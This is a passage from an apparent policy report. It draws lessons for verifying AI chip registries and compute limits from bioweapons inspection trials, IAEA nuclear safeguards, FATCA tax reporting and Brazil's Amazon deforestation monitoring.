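He also said that visits would endanger secrets. A factory's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. If the company hid these things, a competitor could accuse it of hiding weapons. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme, so it thought it had the most military secrets to lose. It also objected to some countries' demands that export controls end once the protocol took effect.

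Pearson and colleagues replied that the protocol was always meant to list only the most relevant facilities. National surveys suggested that Italy would declare about 40, Canada 30 to 50, and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, each by up to four people for at most two days. The American drug regulator already carried out about 22,000 inspections a year.

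They also compared the planned rate of visits with the chemical inspectors' plans for 2000, using an estimate of 2,500 declared biological facilities worldwide.

| Type of site | Number of sites | Inspections or visits a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 35 | 25 | About 70% |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | About 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |
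| Biological facilities under the draft protocol | About 2,500 | About 90 | 3.6% |

Verification under the chemical treaty was thus also weak for plants that could make something dangerous but did not normally do so. That kind of flexibility had troubled the West German inspectors. Inspections of the last group of chemical plants began only in May 2000. If 3.6% of declared biological facilities had been visited at random each year, each would have had about a 31% chance of at least one visit in ten years, and the visitors might not have noticed anything.

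Rosenberg defended even infrequent visits because they would deprive a cheat of the best hiding place. A commercial plant provides a good excuse for buying suspicious equipment, according to Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence. If inspectors might visit, a government would have to move the work to a secret site, which would be harder to supply and might attract intelligence agencies' attention. The argument is sensible, but the visits would then be useful only if somebody could find the secret site. Inspections of declared AI data centres would likewise encourage cheats to use undeclared ones, so the inspections would need to be combined with good tracking of chips.

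The protocol's defenders also blamed the United States for some of the weaknesses it complained about. Rosenberg wrote that the United States had insisted on exempting many biodefence sites from declaration, had kept inspectors from taking samples during visits, and had weakened managed access by letting the host control what inspectors could see. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that inspections under the chemical treaty had not compromised sensitive information. He expected to find equally good protection for biological sites.

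Much of the dispute came from different ideas of success. The United States considered a treaty verifiable only if it offered a high chance of detecting a violation before it became a military threat. Rosenberg conceded that the protocol could not do this and argued that it had never been intended to. Pearson and colleagues compared the protocol with the existing convention, under which countries sent in voluntary declarations of uneven quality that nobody checked. Both sides could be right, because twelve friendly visits could show that the protocol would improve on voluntary declarations but could hardly show that it would catch a government determined to cheat.

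### Trials, technology, industry or politics?

The trials do not explain why one effort succeeded and the other failed. About a dozen countries ran trials in each field, and in both the organisers found that inspectors could learn something useful without taking away a company's secrets.

The differences between chemical and biological technology explain more. The West German inspectors could compare tonnes of raw material with tonnes of product, but a tiny sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity. A plant's operators can also destroy a culture quickly. Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, told the U.S. Senate that chemical weapons are somewhat easier to monitor than biological ones. According to the Acronym Institute, James Sheaks, an American official responsible for verification, testified in June 2001 that biological weapons sites have no distinctive features that an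 outsider could see.

But biology was just as hard to inspect in September 2000, when the American government still supported the talks. That month Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the protocol would not solve the problem but would make "an important and useful contribution". Ten months later the United States said that no amendment could make the text acceptable. A new president had taken office in between, and no technical discovery explains the change.

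Industry's support also differed. American chemical companies hosted trials and helped write the inspection rules. American drug and biotechnology companies were much warier, though Rosenberg points out that European ones, often parts of the same multinationals, worked with governments that supported the protocol. This suggests companies were partly following their governments' lead. She also accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and using them as a pretext, but she was campaigning for the protocol and offers little evidence.

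Some industry scientists later took the other side. In 2004 CSIS published plans by 14 American experts for five-day trial inspections of drug companies. Inspectors would examine documents, interview staff and test the final product, while the company could black out confidential details unrelated to weapons. The experts openly doubted the claim that nobody could verify the biological treaty, and said people were making it without the facts to support it.

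The political conditions were much better for the chemical treaty than for the biological protocol. The Soviet Union was becoming more open, and Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* describes rapid progress in 1989, with large international conferences in Paris and Canberra. President George H. W. Bush personally pushed for an agreement. Bill Clinton supported the biological protocol but, in Rosenberg's account, left it to officials who could not agree, and the next administration was suspicious of arms treaties in general. The protocol might have failed even with American support, since China, Iran, Pakistan, Libya and Cuba also had serious objections.

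Two cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Politics probably decided whether the major powers would accept inspections, and the difficulty of inspecting for biological weapons probably gave the United States a respectable reason to refuse. The trials mattered most after governments had decided they wanted an agreement, because negotiators could then use the results to improve the treaty's text.

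Governments have continued voluntary visits on a small scale. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes a 2015 exercise in which experts from three countries visited five facilities, and another at a German military laboratory in 2016. Yet three decades after the protocol talks began, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still included compliance and verification among the subjects under discussion.

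### What a willing host leaves untested

The trial at the West German plant gave no estimate of how often inspectors would miss cheating, because nobody had hidden nerve gas there for them to find. The inspectors could still have raised a false alarm. The company had also agreed to take part, and the people who looked at its papers worked for its own government. A foreign inspector might have learned more from the same papers, or a competitor in the inspector's country might have wanted to see them.

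A host could make a trial inspection harder by hiding something and challenging inspectors to find it. It could also invite foreigners to choose the site and write part of the report. Rosenberg wrote that, by 2001, serious observers would believe further American trials only if they were multilateral and the organizers made a special effort to show that the trials were unbiased.

A government can learn a good deal about its own proposal from even an easy trial. West Germany learned that five people could check one product in a day if they prepared well, that they needed access to commercial records, and that the draft rules dealt badly with flexible equipment. It learned this because its officials were following the draft treaty. Governments enforcing today's AI laws are testing different rules, which national legislatures wrote for companies. To repeat the chemical trials for AI, a government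 could try to carry out the inspection articles of a draft such as MIRI's at a commercial data centre, then send other governments a list of the problems it found.

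## What did national nuclear accounting contribute to international inspections?

Officials inspecting a West German chemical plant in 1989 compared what went in with what came out. Nuclear inspectors had been doing the same with uranium and plutonium since the 1960s. They have to be much more exact, because about eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb and a large plant can handle tonnes of it a year. Several governments developed the methods, or opened their own plants to inspectors, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged most countries to accept inspection by the IAEA. A registry of AI chips would depend on the same kind of bookkeeping.

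### Balancing the books

Inspectors divide a nuclear site into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 47 kg in its tanks. That leaves 40 + 800 − 790 − 47 = 3 kg unaccounted for. The gap may be due to theft, to errors in measuring plutonium in tanks of acid, or to the plutonium that always sticks to the pipes. If measurement errors typically move the result by 2 kg either way (one standard deviation), inspectors might raise an alarm only when more than 3.3 kg is unaccounted for. An honest plant would then set off a false alarm one year in twenty, and inspectors would have about a 99% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

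Accounting is less likely to detect a loss of a given size at a larger plant. At a plant that handled ten times as much material with the same percentage error, the typical error would be 20 kg and the alarm threshold would have to be about 33 kg. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would fall to about 11%. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody has moved the material.

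The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, defines their aim as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency has turned this aim into working figures.

| Standard | What it means | Usual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Roughly what a country would need for its first bomb | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium |
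| Timeliness | How soon inspectors should detect a diversion | One month for fresh material that could go straight into a bomb, three months if it is in used reactor fuel, a year for material that needs more processing |
| Detection probability | The chance of noticing that a significant quantity has gone | 90% where the agency wants a high probability |
| False-alarm rate | The chance that an honest plant's accounts look suspicious | 5% or less |

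These figures partly reflect budget limits, because lower ones would require more inspections. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* traces the 8 kg and 25 kg to a United Nations study from the mid-1960s, and reports a widespread belief that a moderately capable country could now make a bomb with less.

### What were the American offers meant to prove?

In 1962 the United States invited the IAEA to inspect four of its civilian reactors. American officials explained why in congressional hearings, published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said the government wanted to test the system, give inspectors practice, and show its conviction that inspections were reasonable and effective. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the agency, said that inspecting the American reactors was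 also meant to show that inspections did not intrude on national sovereignty.

The offer worked well as a test. By May 1965 the agency had made 23 inspections at five American reactors. The largest was Yankee in Massachusetts, which could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. Two of the three inspections at Yankee were unannounced, and on the last of them a single Argentine inspector arrived one morning. These inspections were a better demonstration than a government inspecting itself, because the inspectors worked for an international body. They included a Hungarian and a Soviet citizen, although the agency tried to send people the host would accept.

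However, when a congressman asked which other countries had followed this example and offered up their reactors, he was told that none had so far. He said he would like "a little quid pro quo".

American supplies did much more to spread inspections. The United States had sold reactors and fuel to many countries on condition that American officials could inspect them, and it now wanted the IAEA to take over. According to Fischer, all of these customers except Japan at first objected strenuously, because they preferred American inspectors to strangers who might come from a hostile country. But their agreements were coming up for renewal and they still needed the fuel. Seaborg told Congress that Washington had granted Israel only short extensions while trying to persuade it to accept IAEA inspection. Once Israel agreed, it got a ten-year extension. By April 1965 the agency had taken over American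 inspection duties in 12 countries.

The American example also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union, after opposing IAEA inspections for years, suddenly supported them in June 1963. Fischer considers the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China, but thinks the underlying cause was worry about West Germany's nuclear industry, which Moscow wanted inspected.

In August and September 1967 the United States let the agency try a harder inspection. Ten inspectors stayed at a plant in West Valley, New York, while it reprocessed ten tons of used fuel from the Yankee reactor, dissolving the fuel to recover the uranium and plutonium. They left less than 0.3% of the material unaccounted for. That was impressive for a first attempt, but at a plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs.

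President Lyndon Johnson made a much broader offer that December, while governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would require inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and some of them complained that this would burden their industries but not their American, Soviet and British competitors. Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the agency except those with direct national security significance. Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, describes this as an effort to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. The offer could not show that inspectors would detect cheating, because the United States already had the bomb and had no reason to divert civilian plutonium in secret.

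The resulting agreement took more than ten years to reach the Senate, by which time the treaty had been in force for eight years. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, found that inspections in the countries with nuclear weapons had remained extremely limited, mainly because they cost money and added little. A 1996 estimate was that covering every nuclear material site in those countries and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspectors' work a year, when the agency was using 8,200 for everything it did. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's findings for the five recognised nuclear powers still covered only "selected facilities".

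An AI treaty would make such an offer more meaningful because it would bind the United States and China to the same limits as everyone else. If they opened their data centres, inspectors could check the countries that other governments most wanted to check.

### Karlsruhe's few measuring points

West Germany would have to accept inspectors, and its growing nuclear industry had secrets to protect. It was also the country the Soviet Union distrusted most. Researchers at the Nuclear Research Centre in Karlsruhe, led by Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz, looked for a way to check an entire national industry without letting inspectors roam through it.

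The solution was to follow the flow of material by measuring it at a few "strategic points". In a reprocessing plant, for example, inspectors could measure what entered the first tank, what left as product and what left as waste. They could then check whether any material was missing without seeing the machinery in between. Instruments could do much of the work, so fewer people would have to visit.

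This is probably the clearest case in nuclear history of national research shaping an international agreement. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorses the principle of checking the flow of material at strategic points. The model agreement that followed went further by limiting routine inspections to those points and the plant's records. Fischer reports that many of the ideas in both documents were attributed to Häfele and Wirtz.

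The Karlsruhe research helped to meet the inspected country's objection. West German companies feared industrial espionage, and the research gave them a form of inspection they could accept. It did less to reassure the governments that wanted wide access. The United States, the Soviet Union and most of Eastern Europe still pressed for it when governments met in 1970 to write the model agreement. The compromise allowed the agency to carry out "special inspections" beyond the strategic points if it could not otherwise do its job, a power it badly needed twenty years later.

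### Whose accounts does the agency check?

A committee of 48 countries wrote the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, between June 1970 and March 1971. It relies heavily on national accounting. Each country without nuclear weapons must run its own system for measuring nuclear material, estimating the errors, taking inventory and reporting the results. The agency must make full use of that system and avoid duplicating its work. A country with prompt, accurate accounts, kept by officials independent of the plant operators, can expect fewer routine inspections.

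The committee argued over how much to trust those accounts. Japan proposed that the agency check only that a country was running its system, not the system's findings. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on independent measurements, and they won. Under the IAEA model, inspectors therefore treat national accounts as claims to test with their own instruments.

Many countries also built their national systems after the international rule, because the agreement required them to. The great exception was Western Europe, where Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, had a full inspection system by 1958, when the IAEA had none. But that year the United States agreed to let Euratom inspect American supplies itself, which kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The Soviet Union lost any prospect of international inspectors in West Germany and, according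 to Fischer, lost its incentive to help build the IAEA's system as a result. Critics in Washington had warned that other regions might set up their own inspectorates to avoid international ones.

Euratom's head start also gave it more bargaining power later. Its members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until they knew how they would be inspected, and they wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work. The IAEA refused, but accepted an arrangement in which Euratom's inspectors would always spend more days at a plant than the IAEA's. Japan demanded nearly the same terms and got them on condition that it built a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators defended these arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer, a former IAEA official, calls that justification a convenient fiction, since the real purpose was to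 get West Germany and Japan to ratify.

A good national AI inspectorate could likewise give international inspectors a basis for their own work, but also give its government an argument for limiting their access.

### Iraq's accounts were correct

In February 1972, Iraq accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. By the late 1980s, the most sensitive material was highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as reactor fuel. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year and found the fuel where it should have been. The reactors stood at one end of the site, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest.

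After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council sent the IAEA to inspect everything. The declared bomb-usable material was all there, untouched. But the inspectors also found that Iraq had been working on three ways of enriching uranium for weapons, in a programme that Fischer dates to 1981. The programme had employed many thousands of people and would have cost more than $10 billion in an industrial country. It used none of the declared material, so even perfect accounts of that material would not have revealed it.

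The accounts also had a weakness of their own. The agency decided how often to visit based on how much material each reactor held. Each of Iraq's reactors held less than a significant quantity, but together they held enough for a bomb. During the crisis over Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize all of this fuel just after an inspection and make a single weapon before the inspectors returned. Fischer doubts that the plan would have worked, but points out that the agency would have visited at least four times a year instead of two if it had counted the country's material as one total. If inspections under a chip registry depended on the size of each cluster, owners would have a reason to split their chips into smaller clusters.

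Under the 1971 model agreement, the agency could already ask for a special inspection at any location, and if the country refused, the agency's governing board could order the country to comply. Before the Gulf War, the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site because it didn't know where to look. Governments with spy satellites were reluctant to share what they saw, for fear of revealing how well the satellites worked.

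Inspectors took years to find the whole of Iraq's nuclear programme, even with powers that no ordinary treaty would grant. They could go anywhere in the country without notice and copy or remove any document. By September 1994 they had made 634 visits to 151 sites. A defecting scientist had told them about one of the enrichment methods, and American intelligence had told them where to look. Yet they learned of the plan to seize the reactor fuel only in 1995, after a general defected and Iraq handed over a huge cache of papers.

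### From Baghdad to the Additional Protocol

In July 1991 the agency's head, Hans Blix, told its board that inspectors could uncover secret nuclear work if they had information about suspicious sites (including governments' intelligence), a clear right to visit those sites at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. He did not list more accurate nuclear accounts among these conditions.

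North Korea soon tested these ideas. The United States again told the agency where to look, and the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, which Fischer regards as an admission of guilt. The Security Council was more hesitant than it had been over Iraq, where a war had just been won.

Between 1993 and 1997 the agency reworked its whole approach through Programme 93+2. The IAEA explains that it could make some of the changes under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol to provide that authority. Countries that accept the protocol must declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, related research, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, sometimes within hours, and wipe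 surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can decline to sign it, though refusing may attract attention.

These measures make a programme harder to hide, because it needs people, equipment and supplies as well as uranium. A false declaration about one of these may contradict evidence about another. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA now compares what countries declare, what inspectors find, and what appears in open sources such as news reports and scientific papers.

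With only a compute registry, inspectors would have the same limitation as the agency before 1991. They could check the listed chips but not find any others. Evidence that the registry was complete would have to come from sources its compilers did not control, such as satellite images, factory records and defectors. Krawec rates a formal inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to achieve for now, since no international body could demand it. A public database of open-source information about AI would be much easier, because researchers could start one without permission. It would also do more to uncover undeclared sites.

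### A chip behaves more like a reactor than like plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate items with serial numbers, so a closing count has no measurement error, although clerks still make mistakes.

It also helps that so few companies make advanced chips, but that advantage can disappear, as a similar one did in Pakistan. Canada supplied the first fuel for Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi, and the IAEA knew exactly how much because it had monitored the fuel before it left Canada. After Pakistan learned to make its own fuel, the agency had to report in September 1981 that it could no longer verify what was going into the reactor. It reported a similar problem at a reactor in India. Both governments eventually agreed to extra measures. A registry that depended on Nvidia's sales records would have the same problem as China made more of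 its own chips.

The most serious flaw in the analogy is that a forbidden training run doesn't use up chips. A country that puts 8 kg of plutonium into a bomb no longer has it in storage, so the violation creates a gap in the accounts. But a chip owner could carry out a training run between two inspections, and every chip would still be in its rack for the second count.

A closer nuclear parallel is the French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that Israel bombed in 1981, before it began operating. Israel claimed that Iraq planned to surround the core with natural uranium after each inspection, make plutonium in it, and remove the uranium before the next one. Inspectors would have found the declared fuel in place every time. Hans Gruemm, who then ran the agency's inspections, replied that the extra equipment would have been easy to see, that cameras would have recorded people moving it, and that inspectors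 planned to come every two weeks once the reactor had its full load of fuel. French engineers were also due to work there for several years.

The solution for a reusable machine was therefore to monitor the machine itself. The 1971 model agreement is a poor template for this, because Euratom's members had persuaded the committee to apply it only to nuclear material, not to plant and equipment. An AI treaty modelled on it would provide for careful chip counts but reveal little about how the chips were used between counts.

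## How did national tax reporting and forest monitoring become international?

In 2010 the United States passed a law requiring foreign banks to report on their American customers, and more than a hundred governments now send each other similar reports. Brazil has used satellite images to measure the clearing of the Amazon since 1988, and Norway has paid Brazil for clearing less. Both are civil systems that began in one country, but they spread for different reasons. The American law penalized banks that ignored it. Brazil couldn't force Norway to accept its figures, but Norway could look at the images and judge the figures for itself.

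### A penalty that reached foreign banks

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) targets Americans who hide money abroad. Foreign banks, funds and insurers must identify customers who are American taxpayers and report those customers' balances and income every year. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no power to search a bank in Zurich, so the law applies its penalty to money leaving the United States. According to Deloitte, anyone paying American income to a foreign financial institution must withhold 30% unless the institution has registered with the IRS or its country has an agreement with the United States.

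Suppose a bank has three American customers and earns $100 million a year in interest and dividends from American securities. It could lose $30 million a year if it refused to report on those customers, and few banks would think refusing was worth that much.

Domestic privacy or bank-secrecy laws forbade many banks to pass on customers' details, so their governments made agreements with the United States. The IRS's *FATCA information for governments* notes that these agreements remove domestic legal obstacles to compliance. Banks report either to their own tax authority, which forwards the data, or directly to the IRS, depending on the version of the agreement.

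Byrnes (2015) counted 112 agreements by 9 January 2015. Even China had reached an agreement in principle by mid-2014. The 30% penalty had taken effect in July 2014, but governments did not begin exchanging data on a large scale until September 2015. They had therefore agreed to the system before anyone could see whether it caught tax evaders.

### How much of the global standard was American?

In February 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard. Under this standard, a bank in Singapore with a customer living in France reports the account to Singapore's tax authority, which sends the details to France once a year.

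Most of the procedure came from FATCA. *Creating a Globally Workable Compliance Framework for Financial Account Tax Information* (Lawson, 2014) traced the standard to the first model agreement, which the United States had developed with five European governments. In International Tax Review's *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard*, an OECD official said that governments and businesses had pressed the organisation to build on FATCA. The OECD also borrowed from international anti-money-laundering recommendations and a European savings directive.

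The OECD left out two American features. FATCA covers American citizens wherever they live, while the standard goes by where a customer is resident for tax. The standard also has no 30% penalty.

The American law, FATCA, was useful to the OECD mainly as a template. Banks were already paying for systems to identify foreign customers, and a second, incompatible set of rules would have cost them more. But the OECD published its standard before the FATCA penalty took effect, so it copied the design without results showing that it worked.

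Market power probably explains most of why governments signed FATCA agreements so quickly. It explains less of why the standard spread. The law firm Skadden (2014) called FATCA the catalyst for wider cooperation, but the G20 group of large economies had been pressing tax havens since the financial crisis, and governments wanted the revenue. The G20 also asked an international body, the Global Forum, to monitor whether countries adopted the standard. A small tax haven could therefore have adopted it without thinking well of the American system.

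### Where the deposits went

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the Common Reporting Standard reduced foreigners' bank deposits in tax havens by 11.5% in the short term, or about $45 billion. An earlier version of the study used data only up to September 2017, when the first exchanges under the standard were just beginning, so much of this early response must have come from people who expected their banks to report them.

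Over the same period, foreigners' deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. Casi and colleagues point out that the United States was the only major economy that had not committed to the standard. It sends some information to its FATCA partners, but less than it receives. One would expect depositors looking for secrecy to move their money from the havens to the United States, but the two totals do not prove that the same people did so.

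FATCA had similarly mixed effects. According to findings described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, investment from financial accounts in tax havens fell by an estimated $57 billion to $78 billion after the law, but investors also put more into houses and art, which banks do not have to report.

The longer-term results are more encouraging. According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), 116 jurisdictions have begun exchanging data, and their exchanges in 2024 covered 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion. Governments have raised more than €135 billion through voluntary disclosures and related investigations. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) also concludes that the standard has significantly reduced opportunities for tax evasion, though shortcomings remain.

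Countries have found it easier to pass the laws than to run the system. Of 118 jurisdictions that the Global Forum had assessed by late 2025, 97% had an adequate legal framework. The Forum had also reviewed how well the system worked in 108 of them. Of these, 68 were on track, 19 needed substantial improvement and 21 had fundamental deficiencies, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). A second round of reviews sends experts from other countries to meet officials and banks. If many governments copied a national AI registry, a count of their new laws would likewise overstate how well the registries worked.

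### Brazil measures its own forest

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) runs two monitoring systems for the Amazon. PRODES produces the official annual deforestation figure. Analysts compare satellite images taken a year apart, mark the patches of old forest that have disappeared, and exclude land that earlier maps show as cleared. DETER, which began in 2004, sends faster but rougher alerts so that environmental police can reach a site while someone is still cutting.

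INPE publishes its deforestation maps as well as the totals. A sceptic doesn't need Brazil's permission to pick one patch, find an independent satellite image of the same place and see whether the trees are gone.

INPE also publishes an early estimate of deforestation and later corrects it. Its early figure for 2024 was 6,288 km² (*Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2024 é de 6.288 km2*, 2024), based on 268 priority images out of the 516 that cover the region (INPE, 2025). The final figure was 6,518 km², 3.7% higher.

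Other organisations take their own measurements. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, has a separate alert system, and the table compares its results with INPE's for the latest year.

| System | Earlier period | Latest period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODES, year to July (early estimates) | 5,796 km² | 3,335 km² | −42% |
| DETER, year to July | About 4,550 km² | 2,874 km² | −37% |
| Imazon, August to June | 3,151 km² | 2,258 km² | −28% |

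The PRODES figures come from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) and *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), the DETER figures from Almeida (2026), and the last row from Imazon's *Sistema de Alerta de Desmatamento* (2026). The three systems use different methods, and Imazon's figures leave out July, so the numbers should not match exactly. An outsider can be confident that clearing fell a lot, but less confident about how much.

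Clearing had fallen even further after 2004, from about 27,800 km² that year to about 4,600 km² in 2012. DETER helped the police, but Brazil also created new reserves and restricted farm credit, and big traders stopped buying soya from newly cleared land. Satellites alone were not enough. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie, 2026) shows that clearing rose again under President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, then fell by about three-quarters in President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's current term. INPE monitored the forest throughout, but the government's willingness to act on INPE's findings changed.

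### What Norway was paying for

Brazil created the Amazon Fund in 2008 to collect foreign donations for protecting the forest. The fund used PRODES to work out how much it could raise:

avoided emissions = (average past clearing − this year's clearing) × CO₂ per hectare

For 2006, the fund compared about 14,000 km² of clearing with an average of 19,500 km² over the previous ten years. The difference is 550,000 hectares. At 367 tonnes of CO₂ per hectare, that is about 200 million tonnes, and at $5 a tonne Brazil could seek about $1 billion in donations. A panel of scientists checked the calculation. At those rates, INPE's correction to its 2024 figure would have been worth about $42 million, so even a modest error in the maps could matter.

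Norway became by far the largest donor. It was under no pressure from Brazil and could compare Brazil's maps with independent images. Its support is the best evidence in either case that a working national system can persuade a foreign government. But Norway already wanted to pay for forest protection and was looking for a country where it could, and PRODES gave it a way to do so.

The United Nations was writing rules for such payments at the same time. In 2010 its climate conference asked developing countries that wanted to take part to set up national forest monitoring, and rules agreed in 2013 added technical assessments by outside experts. In 2014 Brazil became the first country to submit a baseline for assessment, which used PRODES data and covered only the Amazon, as a first step towards a national one. Brazil had argued since 2006 for payments based on national results, and PRODES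 made that proposal credible. Its influence on other countries is harder to judge, and many of them had their own reasons to want the money.

### When the president called the figures lies

In July 2019, as DETER's alerts rose sharply, Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that INPE's figures were lies and suggested that its director, Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão defended the data publicly, and the government dismissed him in early August.

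INPE continued to publish its figures. In November 2019, it released an early estimate of 9,762 km² of clearing for the year to July, up 29.5% on the previous year, which supported the warning in DETER's alerts. In 2020 it raised the figure to 10,129 km². The government would have struggled to publish a false total, because other groups could have compared the maps with their own images. It still had some control over when the figures came out. INPE's report for 2021, which showed another large increase, was dated late October, but the government released it only after that year's UN climate conference ended in November.

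The Amazon Fund did not hold up as well. Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran it, Norway suspended its payments in August 2019, and the fund approved no new projects until Lula returned to office in 2023. By June 2026, the fund had received R$5.3 billion and approved 153 projects (Rosso, *Fundo Amazônia quadruplica ritmo anual de aprovações desde a retomada*, 2026). In November, Norway announced another payment, citing a 70% fall in clearing over four years (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation*, 2026).

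Brazil came close to another change of direction in October 2026, when Lula won re-election over Bolsonaro's son Flávio by 51.78% to 48.21% (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil*). Flávio Bolsonaro has refused to concede.

FATCA has stayed in force under presidents of both parties, although many Republicans wanted to repeal it. Because it is an act of Congress, it was harder to undo than the Biden administration's AI reporting order.

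### Are AI chips more like bank accounts or trees?

| | Tax reporting | Amazon monitoring | AI chip tracking and registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the data? | Barely; they mostly rely on banks and foreign tax authorities | Yes, with their own images | Partly; they can see big sites and trade figures, but not every chip |
| Who bears the cost? | Banks and governments | Brazil runs the system; donors reward results | Mainly chip makers, data-centre owners and regulators |
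| Is there pressure to join? | Yes, through the 30% penalty and later the G20 | No penalty, but a chance of payment | The United States could make chip exports conditional on tracking |
| Did it survive a change of government? | Yes | The monitoring did; the fund stopped for years | The first American reporting duty did not |

A chip registry works much like tax reporting. In both, private companies hold the records and want to keep them confidential, and a government that receives a list cannot easily tell what is missing. A company could also move its work to hardware that the rules don't cover, as some investors moved money into art.

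If the United States made tracking a condition of buying its chips, many countries would probably agree, as they did with FATCA. Their agreement would be little evidence that they found the tracking convincing. The pressure would also be weakest on China, which can make some of its own chips, whereas no foreign bank could replace the American financial market. And if Washington tracked chips abroad but exempted its own, the system would omit the country with the most AI compute, repeating the gap in the tax standard.

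Big data centres are the closest parallel to forests, because anyone with satellite images can look for them. Outsiders can also make checks using public trade figures, as Epoch AI did for Malaysian servers. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its chips have computed. Cleared land stays visible for years, so someone who doubted Brazil's 2019 figure could still check it against old images.

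Norway also had much less to lose by trusting Brazil than the United States or China would have by trusting the other on AI. If PRODES had been badly wrong, Norway would have wasted some money on a good cause. A government that kept its own AI projects small because it believed a rival's false registry could end up much less powerful than that rival.

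## What would a national AI programme have to show another government?

A government deciding whether to rely on a rival's AI registry would want stronger evidence than Norway needed from Brazil. It would also want the programme's operators to state in advance what result would count as a failure. Otherwise they could catch a few cheats and decide afterwards that this was good enough.

The table sets a test for each step of the argument from demonstration. The 90% detection rate follows the IAEA's practice for nuclear material, and the other pass marks are illustrations.

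| Step | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The measure runs at home | Outside auditors compare the registry with the racks at sites they choose, including government sites | Fewer than one entry in 1,000 wrong, four quarters in a row |
| It detects what a treaty would ban | Organisers secretly stage training runs just above the treaty's limit | 90% caught within 30 days, at most one false accusation a year |
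| It works against a cheat who hides | A well-funded team picks its own site, hardware and disguise | The same 90%, with the cost of every successful attack published |
| Outsiders can believe it without learning secrets | Foreign participants take their own readings, and another team tries to extract secrets from them | Both sides reach the same verdicts, and nothing leaks beyond an agreed list |
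| Other states could copy it | A country with no power over chip makers runs the system with its own staff | Similar detection and error rates |
| Breaches have consequences | Officials respond to a staged breach, including one in a state laboratory | The run stops within days of the first alarm |

The treaty determines what size of violation a national programme must show it can detect. Under MIRI's draft, a system that reliably caught training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP but missed runs of 10²⁴ would be inadequate.

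### How many trials make a pass?

A mediocre system can catch a few violations by luck. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 90% of violations, testers have to stage 29 violations and see it catch them all, because a system that caught exactly 90% would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). If it misses one, they have to stage 46 in total and see it catch the other 45. Catching five out of five would show only that the true rate is probably above 55%.

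Staging violations at full size can be expensive. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so 29 would cost about $40 million. Twenty-nine runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $4 billion. Organisers could reduce the cost by using training runs that companies wanted to do anyway and asking the companies to hide them from the inspectors.

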